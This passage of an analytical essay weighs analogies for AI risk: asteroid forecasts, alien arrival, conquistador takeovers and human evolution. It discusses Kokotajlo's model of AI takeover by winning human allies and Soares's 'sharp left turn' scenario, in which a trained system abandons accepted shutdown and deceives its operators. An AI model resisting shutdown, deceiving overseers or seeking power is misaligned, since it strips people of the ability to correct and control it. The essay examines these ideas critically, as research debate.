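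That result corresponds to a change in speed of about 2.7 millimeters per second. By the formula above, the same push on an asteroid of that size heading for Earth would take about 25 years to work. An asteroid 60 meters wide has about a sixteenth of the mass, so the same spacecraft might need less than two years. Astronomers can work out how much warning they need by estimating an asteroid's mass, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how long it will take to make superintelligence safe.

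Even with an asteroid, the path is easier to predict than the response to a push. When a NASA spacecraft hit the asteroid Dimorphos, the deflection was larger than models had predicted, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft arrived four years later and found a crater almost as wide as the asteroid. Dimorphos used to keep the same face toward its larger companion, as the Moon does toward the Earth, but now it tumbles chaotically. Hera also found hundreds of boulders moving around the two asteroids, which nobody had expected.

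Engineers can learn from such surprises because they can practice on a harmless asteroid. AI companies can similarly test safety methods on today's models, but those methods may not work on a far more capable system.

### How an impact forecast works

Astronomers measure an asteroid's position on several nights and work out which orbits fit the measurements. They then calculate where each orbit would put the asteroid on the date of the possible impact. The impact probability is the share of these orbits that hit Earth, weighted by how likely each orbit is.

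A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024. It was between 40 and 90 meters wide, large enough to devastate a local area, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. The table gives estimates from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date in February 2025 | Probability of impact |
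|---|---|
| Early in the month | 2.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

The 3.1% figure was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA (2025), whose estimate peaked at 2.8%, explained that such a rise is normal. Better measurements shrink the region where the asteroid might be, and as long as the Earth is still inside that region, the Earth takes up a larger share of it.

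Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to pass anywhere along a line 1.27 million kilometers long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometers across, so the probability of a hit is 1%. If new observations rule out half of the line, there is an even chance that the probability doubles to 2%, because the Earth is in the remaining half, or drops to zero, because it isn't. Most of these scares therefore end suddenly, often just after the probability peaks.

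Only about one in 32 asteroids whose estimated chance of hitting Earth reaches 3.1% should go on to hit it, so the estimate's fall in February 2025 did not show that the earlier figure was wrong.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, and astronomers expected to lose sight of it until 2028. But they found two brief opportunities to look for it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. According to *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact*, the new images reduced the uncertainty more than 30-fold. The asteroid should miss the Moon's center by about 22,900 kilometers.

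### What AI researchers expect

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) used the asteroid to argue that humanity was ignoring a warning from its own experts. He asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He then cited a recent survey in which, he wrote, half of AI researchers gave AI at least the same chance. His title comes from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and the media fail to take an approaching comet seriously. Tegmark rephrased common replies to warnings about AI as if they were about the asteroid. For example, the worry that China will get ahead became "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first".

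His source was AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The organizers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The survey asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Of those who answered this question, 48% gave at least 10% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5%, and a quarter of respondents gave it 0%.

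"Half of AI researchers" is therefore a fair rounding of the replies, but "causing human extinction" is narrower than the question. Another question in the survey, closer to what Tegmark meant, asked for the chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI and that this will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those asked gave 10% or more. However, the median for extinction or loss of power from AI for any reason was only 5%, even though a broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one. Different people answered the two questions, so the mismatch may be due to chance. The more specific scenario may also have seemed more believable.

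*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey from October 2023, with 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so Tegmark's "half" is at the top of that range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the most general question about extinction or severe loss of power was again 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

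Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15% of those contacted took the 2023 survey, but the invitation did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also points out that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, which is good evidence against a large bias. By contrast, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who had chosen to attend, gave an average of 50.5% before the event.

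The same finding is a reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement. An astronomer could not have arrived at NASA's 3.1% for 2024 YR4 without looking at the data. Grace and colleagues warn that the forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth.

When the asteroid's estimated chance of impact peaked, NASA's and ESA's figures differed by 0.3 percentage points. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates of AI risk that range much more widely, from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to over 95% for Yudkowsky. Yoshua Bengio, who like LeCun is a pioneer of deep learning, is at 20%. Some of this gap comes from people answering different questions, since "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of control.

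Recent estimates by people at AI companies are no easier to compare. In September 2026, a senior researcher at Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", CBS News reported. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies him as Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, and gives his time frame as the next decade. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

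Williams's condition matters because people's choices affect the risk. NASA's probability is the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if no one tries to deflect it. Someone who gives a low estimate of the risk from AI may think the technology is safe, or may think it is dangerous but expect governments to intervene.

### An asteroid that people are building

| | Asteroid | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
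| Basis of the forecast | Well-tested laws of motion | Judgment, with no tested model |
| Effect of more data | Moves the probability toward 0% or 100% | Has not brought experts into agreement |
| Date | Known to the day | Uncertain by decades |
| Who would gain from its arrival | Nobody | Its makers, and perhaps everyone |
| Where it comes from | Nature | Companies and governments |
| Who has to act to prevent it | One capable space agency | Everyone able to build it |

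Russell's conclusion holds despite these differences. It requires only a serious chance of trouble, an uncertain preparation time and some useful work to do now. It does not depend on a predictable path or an exact probability, and not knowing the arrival date makes his case stronger.

A small probability can still deserve attention. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notification when the chance of impact reaches 1% (IAWN, 2025). But astronomers responded to 2024 YR4 by booking telescope time, not by launching a spacecraft. Similarly, AI Impacts suggests that the right response to its survey is often urgent further analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers.

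Waiting for better data is riskier with AI than with an asteroid. The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell almost to zero nearly eight years before the possible impact date. If it had risen instead, engineers would have had most of that time to act. Estimates of AI risk may not settle before superintelligence arrives, so a government that waited for experts to agree might wait too long.

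The expectation that everyone would cooperate does not carry over to AI, because AI could bring benefits and an asteroid would not. The average respondent in the 2022 survey gave a 24% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome from AI and 14% to an extremely bad one. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore still disagree about whether to stop developing AI. *Don't Look Up* had to add a similar motive to its plot, in which the president calls off the deflection mission so that a company can mine the comet.

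Tegmark replies that superintelligence will bring these benefits only if its goals are aligned with ours, and that a pause would allow time to work on this. A successful pause would only delay the benefits, though people who died in the meantime would miss out. How long the pause should last depends on how big the risk is and how much the extra time would reduce it, and the asteroid analogy doesn't help estimate either.

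AI is in one way easier to control than an asteroid. People could in principle stop building more advanced AI without inventing anything new, but they can't stop an asteroid just by deciding to. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

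Stopping AI is difficult because so many people would have to agree. Economists call asteroid defense a "best-shot" problem, because one successful mission protects everyone. NASA could hit Dimorphos without asking other countries to give anything up. Stopping AI is closer to a "weakest-link" problem, in which a single holdout can undo everyone else's restraint. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concludes that a halt would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate.

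## Aliens and conquerors: the arrival of a stronger party

Some writers compare advanced AI to the arrival of beings who have their own aims and are more capable than we are. They may imagine aliens, or point to the small groups of Europeans who conquered large parts of the world in the sixteenth century. An asteroid, by contrast, has no aims and can't outwit the people trying to deflect it.

### The message from space

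In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a 2014 newspaper article prompted by a film, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek imagined a superior alien civilization sending the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." They doubted that humanity would simply reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", but thought it was doing more or less that with AI, since only a few nonprofit institutes were seriously studying the risks.

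Russell used the idea again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's Will Henshall retells it, the aliens send an email warning that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is "currently out of office". In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, along with more than 30,000 other people. He later told Henshall that governments had become more receptive and that "humanity returned to the office" that month. But he also thought general-purpose AI had become more likely to arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

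The argument for preparing holds even if nobody knows what the aliens want. Centauri Dreams (2010), a blog about interstellar travel, describes two common expectations of alien contact, that it would devastate humanity or that it would bring new science. Suppose preparing would lower the chance of devastation from 20% to 15%. Preparing is then worth up to 5% of everything we stand to lose, even though the visitors are probably friendly.

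Like Russell's asteroid, the visitors are certain to come and their date is roughly known, but nobody can be sure that superintelligence will arrive, or roughly when. It is also hard to know how to prepare for visitors whose aims and abilities are unknown, so the imaginary message is a much better argument for research and planning than for any particular policy.

### Harari's "alien intelligence"

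The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, treats "AI" as short for "alien intelligence", by which he means that it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. He also calls AI an agent rather than a tool, because it can start to make decisions itself, whereas people decide what a printing press prints.

Fortune (2023) reported that in September 2023 Harari imagined an alien species arriving in five years and conceded that "maybe they will be nice". He was still worried because he thought superintelligent machines could bring "the end of the period dominated by human beings".

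At Davos in January 2026 he compared AIs to immigrants instead. He said millions would cross borders without visas, take jobs and change local cultures, while staying loyal to a foreign company or government, most probably American or Chinese. He asked leaders whether their countries would recognize AIs as legal persons, with the right to own property and file lawsuits. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he also told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots, only for the mercenaries to like the country and take it over.

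The monk Bede wrote the best-known version of this story almost 300 years later, and historians doubt much of it. But the story is in one way a better comparison than an alien arrival, because Vortigern invited the newcomers to help him against his rivals. Companies and governments are adopting AI for similar reasons. They could refuse it, though each would risk falling behind the others.

### Aliens made on Earth

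Ray Kurzweil rejects the comparison. "This is not an alien invasion of intelligent machines from Mars," he said in 2017 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He argued that people have always made tools to extend their reach, and that they will merge with AI and become smarter.

Kurzweil is right that AI's origin matters. Nobody can choose what kind of aliens will come, but developers can try to shape an AI's goals or decide not to build it. Preparing for AI is therefore more likely to work, which gives people more reason to do it. But making or importing something doesn't guarantee control over it. In 1859 a settler in Australia released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and their descendants overran much of the continent.

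AI also learns from human writing, so it is much more familiar with people than aliens would be. This should make misunderstandings less likely, but it also gives AI an advantage that human invaders often lacked. Cortés needed two interpreters to talk to the Aztecs, one to translate his Spanish into Mayan and another to translate the Mayan into Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. A modern AI model can already use the languages of nearly everyone it might try to persuade.

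Developers can read and change every number inside a model, though they don't understand what most of the numbers do. They can also copy the model and put it in the same situation a thousand times, whereas Aztec rulers had no way to test how Cortés would act before he arrived.

Finally, aliens who could cross interstellar space would be far ahead of us on the day they landed. AI, by contrast, has been in daily use for years in weaker forms, which undermines the idea of a single arrival date and means people can learn from its mistakes while they are still small. This gradual arrival is less reassuring about control, because methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. People also come to depend on AI as they get used to it, which makes it harder to remove.

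### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Nobody has met an alien, so fears about them rest on other evidence. Livio (2015) notes in *Intelligent Machines* that Hawking based his 2010 warning about advanced aliens on human history: "We only have to look at ourselves." If the evidence comes from human conquests, it makes sense to examine those directly.

Daniel Kokotajlo did so in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. The table uses his figures and his judgments about each case.

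| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| Force | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | 168 soldiers | Usually about 1,000 men |
| Opponent | Aztec Empire, several million people | Inca Empire, larger still | Several states around the Indian Ocean |
| Result | Captured the capital in 1521 | Captured the emperor at their first meeting; Spanish rule complete by 1572 | Took key ports by 1513 |
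| New weapons for the opponent? | Yes | Yes | No; some enemies had more cannons |
| Epidemic? | Yes, partway through | Yes | No |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region even if it has a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place, quarrels internally, and has only somewhat better technology and strategy. Cortés's expedition, for example, was illegal, and he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo infers that an AI takeover is less implausible than people often think, at least in "mildly favorable circumstances".

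He argues that an AI might need only better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda to prevail. He rejects a simple model in which it would need more power than the rest of the world combined, and therefore almost magical technology. He also suggests that the conflict might be between two groups of people rather than between humans and robots. One group might follow the advice of AIs and defeat the other, and the AIs might end up as the real rulers.

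Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use all his equipment and then left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the Spanish and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

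This explanation creates a problem for the comparison, because no AI has experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo replies that greater intelligence might substitute for that experience. It might, but the conquistadors are not evidence for this, since they were no more intelligent than the people they conquered.

He described himself as a non-historian when he wrote the essay. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since been reading history books and that his overall opinion had not changed.

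### Allies and disease

By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards therefore made up about 1% of his army, which was roughly as large as the Aztec one. The familiar figure of 500 Spaniards is misleading because it leaves out these allies. The victory needs less explanation than how the Spaniards came to rule the alliance that won it.

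The historian Matthew Restall emphasizes these allies in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, which a commenter cites in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk. Many of Mexico's peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against the strongest local power. After the conquest, the Spanish mostly left local elites in place and ruled through them. Restall also plays down Cortés's genius, since Spanish captains in the Caribbean routinely sought allies and seized rulers.

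In the talk, Kokotajlo models a takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings more allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. If he is right, an AI's chances would depend less on its initial resources than on whether people had reasons to side with it.

The Spaniards' technological lead was also probably more than modest. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards gave up metal armor for Aztec cloth armor. But they had steel swords and horses, and a few riders could scatter thousands of soldiers who had never faced cavalry. The Aztecs had no iron weapons, which had spread through the Near East around 1200 BC, some 2,700 years before Cortés landed, so the lead was enormous when measured in years of progress.

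Afonso is a better example of a modest lead, but his conquests were also the smallest of the three, since he wanted ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo's account slightly overstates even this success, because Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. None of the three cases shows a slightly superior force conquering a healthy, united empire.

Disease is the most disputed factor. Some of Kokotajlo's critics regard it as the main reason for the European conquests in the Americas. Smallpox came to Mexico with the force sent to arrest Cortés and reached Tenochtitlan only after the Aztecs had driven him out in the summer of 1520. It then killed Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor as emperor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies, and the surviving defenders still fought hard. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before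 Pizarro's conquest began, and two of his sons then fought a civil war over the throne.

Kokotajlo thinks disease helped the Spaniards mainly by causing chaos they could exploit. One defense of his view is that even if disease destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one. But a society that loses most of its people and leaders may lose far more of its strength than of its population, because nobody is left to coordinate the survivors. The evidence better supports the claim that a small group can take over a society in crisis than the claim that it can take over any society.

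### What local rulers could have known and done

Moctezuma had some warning. Spanish ships explored the Mexican coast in 1517 and 1518, and Cortés entered Tenochtitlan about seven months after he landed. Aztec envoys could count his men and describe his weapons, but they could hardly have predicted smallpox or how many more Spaniards would come. Anyone who knew what Spanish captains had done in the Caribbean could have predicted the danger of letting Cortés near Moctezuma, but no one in Tenochtitlan had that information. People today are better placed because they can study how earlier AI systems behaved.

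The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, had the best chance to stop Cortés. They fought him in 1519 before joining him, and sheltered him when he came back in 1520 after heavy losses. Their choice was arguably reasonable, since the Aztecs were a known threat and the Spanish later gave Tlaxcala privileges that other towns lacked. But the rivals, each pursuing its own interests, together lost control of Mexico to the Spanish. A country that feared losing to another might make a similar bargain with an AI it did not fully trust.

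Resistance was harder once the Spaniards were in charge. Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco, his capital. The Mapuche in Chile did better. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how the Spaniards fought. The Mapuche kept much of their land until the 1880s, probably in part because they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture.

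Japan received a warning much like the aliens' message. In 1852 the Dutch, the only Europeans allowed to trade there, told the Japanese government that an American naval expedition would come the following year. The government did little to prepare, and in July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan gave in, then bought and copied Western technology quickly enough to stay independent, although the same government fell in 1868.

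The Japanese had time to catch up because the Americans mostly wanted access to ports and supplies. The Japanese could also learn to build the same ships and guns. People might not be able to catch up with a superintelligence in this way, because its advantage would be intelligence itself, like the advantage humans have over chimpanzees.

### Collecting the losing encounters

In 2026 the economist James Miller assembled a much larger set of historical precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. His examples of a stronger party taking over include Cortés and Pizarro, the Normans in England, and the British East India Company. The Company came to India to trade and ended up governing much of it. Its history suggests that even if we know what newcomers want when they arrive, we may not be able to predict what they will want once they have power.

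Miller argues that groups with very different goals, such as the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979, all tried to control the army, the courts and the press because power is useful for almost any purpose. This gives some historical support to the idea that an AI would seek power whatever its goals. The Amish are a counterexample, since they also have firm goals but have never tried to take control of an army.

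Some of the precedents involve dependence on a technology rather than a conqueror. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, dates from 1989 and had no built-in security. Engineers know about its flaws but can't switch it off without halting the internet, so they add partial fixes. An AI that ran essential services might be similarly hard to remove, even if it never resisted. But governments eventually got rid of leaded gasoline, although most of the world's cars once ran on it.

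Miller looked for cases that ended badly, so his collection cannot show how often encounters with a stronger party end badly. The same list of ten takeovers could come from twelve encounters, in which case the stronger party took over 83% of the time, or from a hundred, in which case it did so 10% of the time. A fairer test would start with all the encounters of some kind, such as every European landing in the Americas before 1600, and count how many led to conquest.

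Selection bias matters less for the claim that a takeover is possible, which needs only one good example. It also matters less to someone looking for weaknesses to fix, just as a bank can learn from successful robberies without knowing how many robbers failed.

Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking. He knew about Cortés and Pizarro, predicted he would find a similar conqueror from the same region and period, and then found Afonso. That is some evidence of a pattern, but a search for successful conquerors will miss the failures. When someone at his talk asked about those, he estimated that six to twelve Spanish parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He gave these failures little weight because there were no other empires like the Aztecs or Incas for them to conquer.

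One conquistador who failed was Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés. In 1528 he marched into Florida with about 300 men, hoping to conquer it, but only four of them survived.

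## The evolution of humans: a new kind of mind and a failed designer

The conquistadors were no more intelligent than the people they defeated, so their victories are poor evidence of what greater intelligence can do. Writers on AI look for that evidence in human evolution, and they draw three arguments from it, each of which could be right even if the other two are wrong. The first is about power. Gorillas now depend on people, and people might come to depend on AI in the same way. The second is about timing. Human abilities grew explosively after a modest change in the brain, and AI's abilities might do the same. The third is about control. Natural selection favored reproduction but produced a species that uses contraception, so AI developers may also end up with a mind that has goals they did not intend.

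### Gorillas and power

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Stuart Russell later named this "the gorilla problem". He wrote that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his conclusion: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

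Human choices have both lowered and raised gorilla numbers, and the gorillas had little influence on either change. Poaching and forest loss cut the mountain gorillas of the Virunga volcanoes to about 250 by 1981, and protection brought them back to about 600 by 2016.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species. Once people build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A very capable machine with a badly specified objective would be dangerous even if it were not conscious and did not invent its own aims. Most people who harm gorillas likewise have nothing against them, but want farmland, timber or minerals.

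The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this kind of argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or tools would probably fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power therefore comes at least partly from culture, technology and cooperation, and a lone AI that was merely smarter than a person might not have much power. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and use technology.

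He gives more weight to another objection, that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, while AI developers choose the training data, decide what to reward and can stop. The gorilla comparison describes what might follow if people lost control of a more intelligent AI, but it doesn't help estimate how likely they are to lose it, or when. Carlsmith used a separate argument with six premises to estimate the risk. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

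### A somewhat larger brain

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago. A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimeters, more than three times the chimpanzee's 400 or so. For most of those six million years our ancestors changed the planet little more than other apes did. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and people have since landed on the Moon. If a fairly small change in the brain had such large effects, a fairly small improvement in AI might too.

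Yudkowsky developed this argument in the 2013 paper that also discusses Fermi's reactor. He used the fossil record to assess how hard it is to build better minds. He found no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before, and by his figure brains grew only about fourfold, not a hundredfold. This is evidence against the theory that every further step in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power. Some people cite that theory as a reason to expect AI's feedback loop to die out.

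Yudkowsky also drew an inference from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking is worth little, natural selection should keep the saving and the brain should shrink, just as a household with well-lit rooms spends less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. But our ancestors' brains grew, so Yudkowsky concluded that improvements in how the brain worked had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Better AI software could similarly make each additional chip more valuable.

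He added that natural selection exerted a fairly constant outside pressure on the brain, whereas an AI could use its growing intelligence to improve itself. If constant pressure was enough for steady progress, growing pressure should produce accelerating progress. This inference depends on the feedback loop described earlier, and the fossil record contains no example of one because apes could not redesign their own brains.

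The evidence is also limited, as Yudkowsky admitted. It comes from a single lineage, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Brain size alone cannot explain much, since evolution can change the size of an organ quickly. Most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees must lie in how the brain is organized, which fossils hardly preserve. We also don't know how much more intelligent a still larger brain would have made us. Bensinger and colleagues point out that the birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright. Developers can give an AI ten times as many chips without meeting any such limit.

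Much of the human advantage may also have come from crossing a threshold in the ability to pass on knowledge. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. Counting the inventor, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − p) people before someone gets it wrong. This is the same sum as for neutrons in a pile below the threshold. The average is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Slightly better learners can therefore accumulate far more knowledge, even if they are only slightly more intelligent.

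If this explains the human takeoff, AI may not be able to repeat it. AI systems already learn from nearly everything people have written down, so they start past that threshold. Yudkowsky replied that he could believe humans had crossed such thresholds, but not that so young a species had crossed all of them. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, add brain tissue when they need it or rewrite the way they think. AI developers can already copy a trained model as often as they like.

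### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* offers another explanation of the human jump. Among the ancestors of chimpanzees, skill at inventing technology or accumulating culture did little for survival, so natural selection hardly favored it. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could have gone unused for millions of years. Once circumstances changed and the skills began to aid survival, they could improve very quickly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes the essay at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

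Christiano gives two reasons why evolution would miss such changes. It cannot select for skills that will only matter many generations later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even when the whole group would benefit. But AI developers are always looking for ways to make AI more useful, so they should find the simple improvements early, and usefulness should grow more steadily. This fits the pattern AI Impacts found in other technologies, where large jumps were most common in features that were not a product's main purpose.

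Yudkowsky answered in his 2021 commentary on the essay that chimpanzees are of little use because their minds are not general. Our distant ancestors practiced none of the physics, chemistry and metallurgy needed to build a nuclear power plant, yet brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals can do all three. Evolution produced those brains from something like a chimpanzee's by adding only a limited number of genes. He infers that some fairly small changes to a mind make it capable in many fields at once, and that AI developers may come across such a change.

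Yudkowsky conceded that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. But he thought Christiano had concluded too quickly from this difference that AI progress would be smooth. The difference may mean that human evolution isn't evidence for a jump in AI progress, but that doesn't make it evidence against one.

Ngo's view is in between. He was 50% confident that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only 30% confident that people will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement to AI. He doubts that anyone who had never seen a culture would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one. AI researchers have overlooked large opportunities before, as when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early form of them in a 1969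 book.

He also points out that developers do not design an AI's abilities directly. They choose a measurable task, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until it does well. If the most valuable abilities are hard to measure, developers may be selecting for something else, as evolution did, and those abilities could then appear suddenly as a by-product. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* replies that simple changes obviously existed, since humans evolved, and that the question is whether people would fail to find equivalent changes for AI.

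Ngo gives a good reason, in a footnote, to expect AI's usefulness to grow gradually. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, so one missing ability can make its other talents worthless, but an AI that can do only half of a job can still be valuable because a person can do the rest. A company would pay for such a system long before it could work alone, and the income from it could fund improvements.

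AI's record so far fits Christiano's account better than Yudkowsky's. Companies have sold a long series of models, most of them somewhat more useful than the last, and METR's time horizons rose smoothly and then faster, without a sudden jump worth ten years of progress. The record cannot rule out a later threshold like the one in human evolution, but we can't use human evolution to predict where the next one is.

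### Contraception and the sharp left turn

Natural selection favors traits that leave more copies of an individual's genes, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors didn't know about genes, but hunger and sexual desire led them to act in ways that generally increased their fitness. People now understand this connection and could plan their lives around it, but they use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, and few men are eager to donate sperm, even though it could give them many more children.

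Nate Soares, who was then leading MIRI, built a prediction about AI on this example in 2022. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, called it the "sharp left turn" and described how it might happen at an imaginary company:

1. The company trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let their operators remove them from a game, avoid needless destruction and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy.
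2. One system begins to reason well far outside its training and masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It needs no special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection among rocket engineers.
3. Its abilities carry over to the new fields because many different tasks have taught it the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and those lessons apply everywhere.
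4. Nothing comparable keeps its goals in place. Accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so getting better at it does not correct a goal that differs from the one the company intended.
5. The system works out that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal. Its trained habit of accepting shutdown gives way, and it deceives its operators if that helps.

The AI would not have to improve itself for this to happen. Humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Soares has in mind an intelligence general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees do not.

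He said in advance that good results on alignment tests would not reassure him. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do. But if both became much more intelligent and learned about genetic fitness, he sees no reason why the chimpanzees would be more likely to give up their hunger and eat only for the sake of their genes. He admitted that his theory is inconvenient because skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. He could change his mind if scientists came to understand intelligence, or if an AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he could not specify those levels beforehand, which makes his prediction nearly as hard to test as Altman's event horizon.

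How badly evolution "failed" is also debatable. There are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so our species has been very successful at copying its genes. People do not pursue fitness as a goal, but until recently the things they pursued mostly promoted it. In most rich countries, birth rates have since fallen below the level needed to replace the population. The corresponding danger with AI is that a system's goals produce the intended results for years, then stop doing so once it has more options.

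### Pope's account of the human takeoff

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that human abilities grew so quickly for a reason that does not apply to AI. Evolution slowly changes the brains animals are born with, and each brain then learns quickly during its lifetime. In most species, nearly everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies. Human culture preserved some of what people learned, so each generation could build on the last.

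Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge accumulates roughly 100,000 times as fast as it could through genes. The brain's ability to learn had been growing gradually for a long time, but progress sped up suddenly when people began passing on what they learned.

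AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models directly, rather than creating millions of small learners, training each for a billion steps and then deleting them all to make one small adjustment. Pope thinks that learning about AI from evolution is like studying a carmaker whose cars explode because the clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have to worry about fires, but not fires caused by landmines.

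He rejects the contraception example for a related reason. Soares worries that an AI trained in one environment will behave differently when its developers put it in another. But the brains of people today have been learning in the modern world since birth. In machine-learning terms, modern and Stone Age people are separate training runs on different data, not one trained model moved to a new environment, so their different behavior is unsurprising. Evolution also had no way to correct a child who was learning the wrong thing, whereas developers can inspect and correct a model during training.

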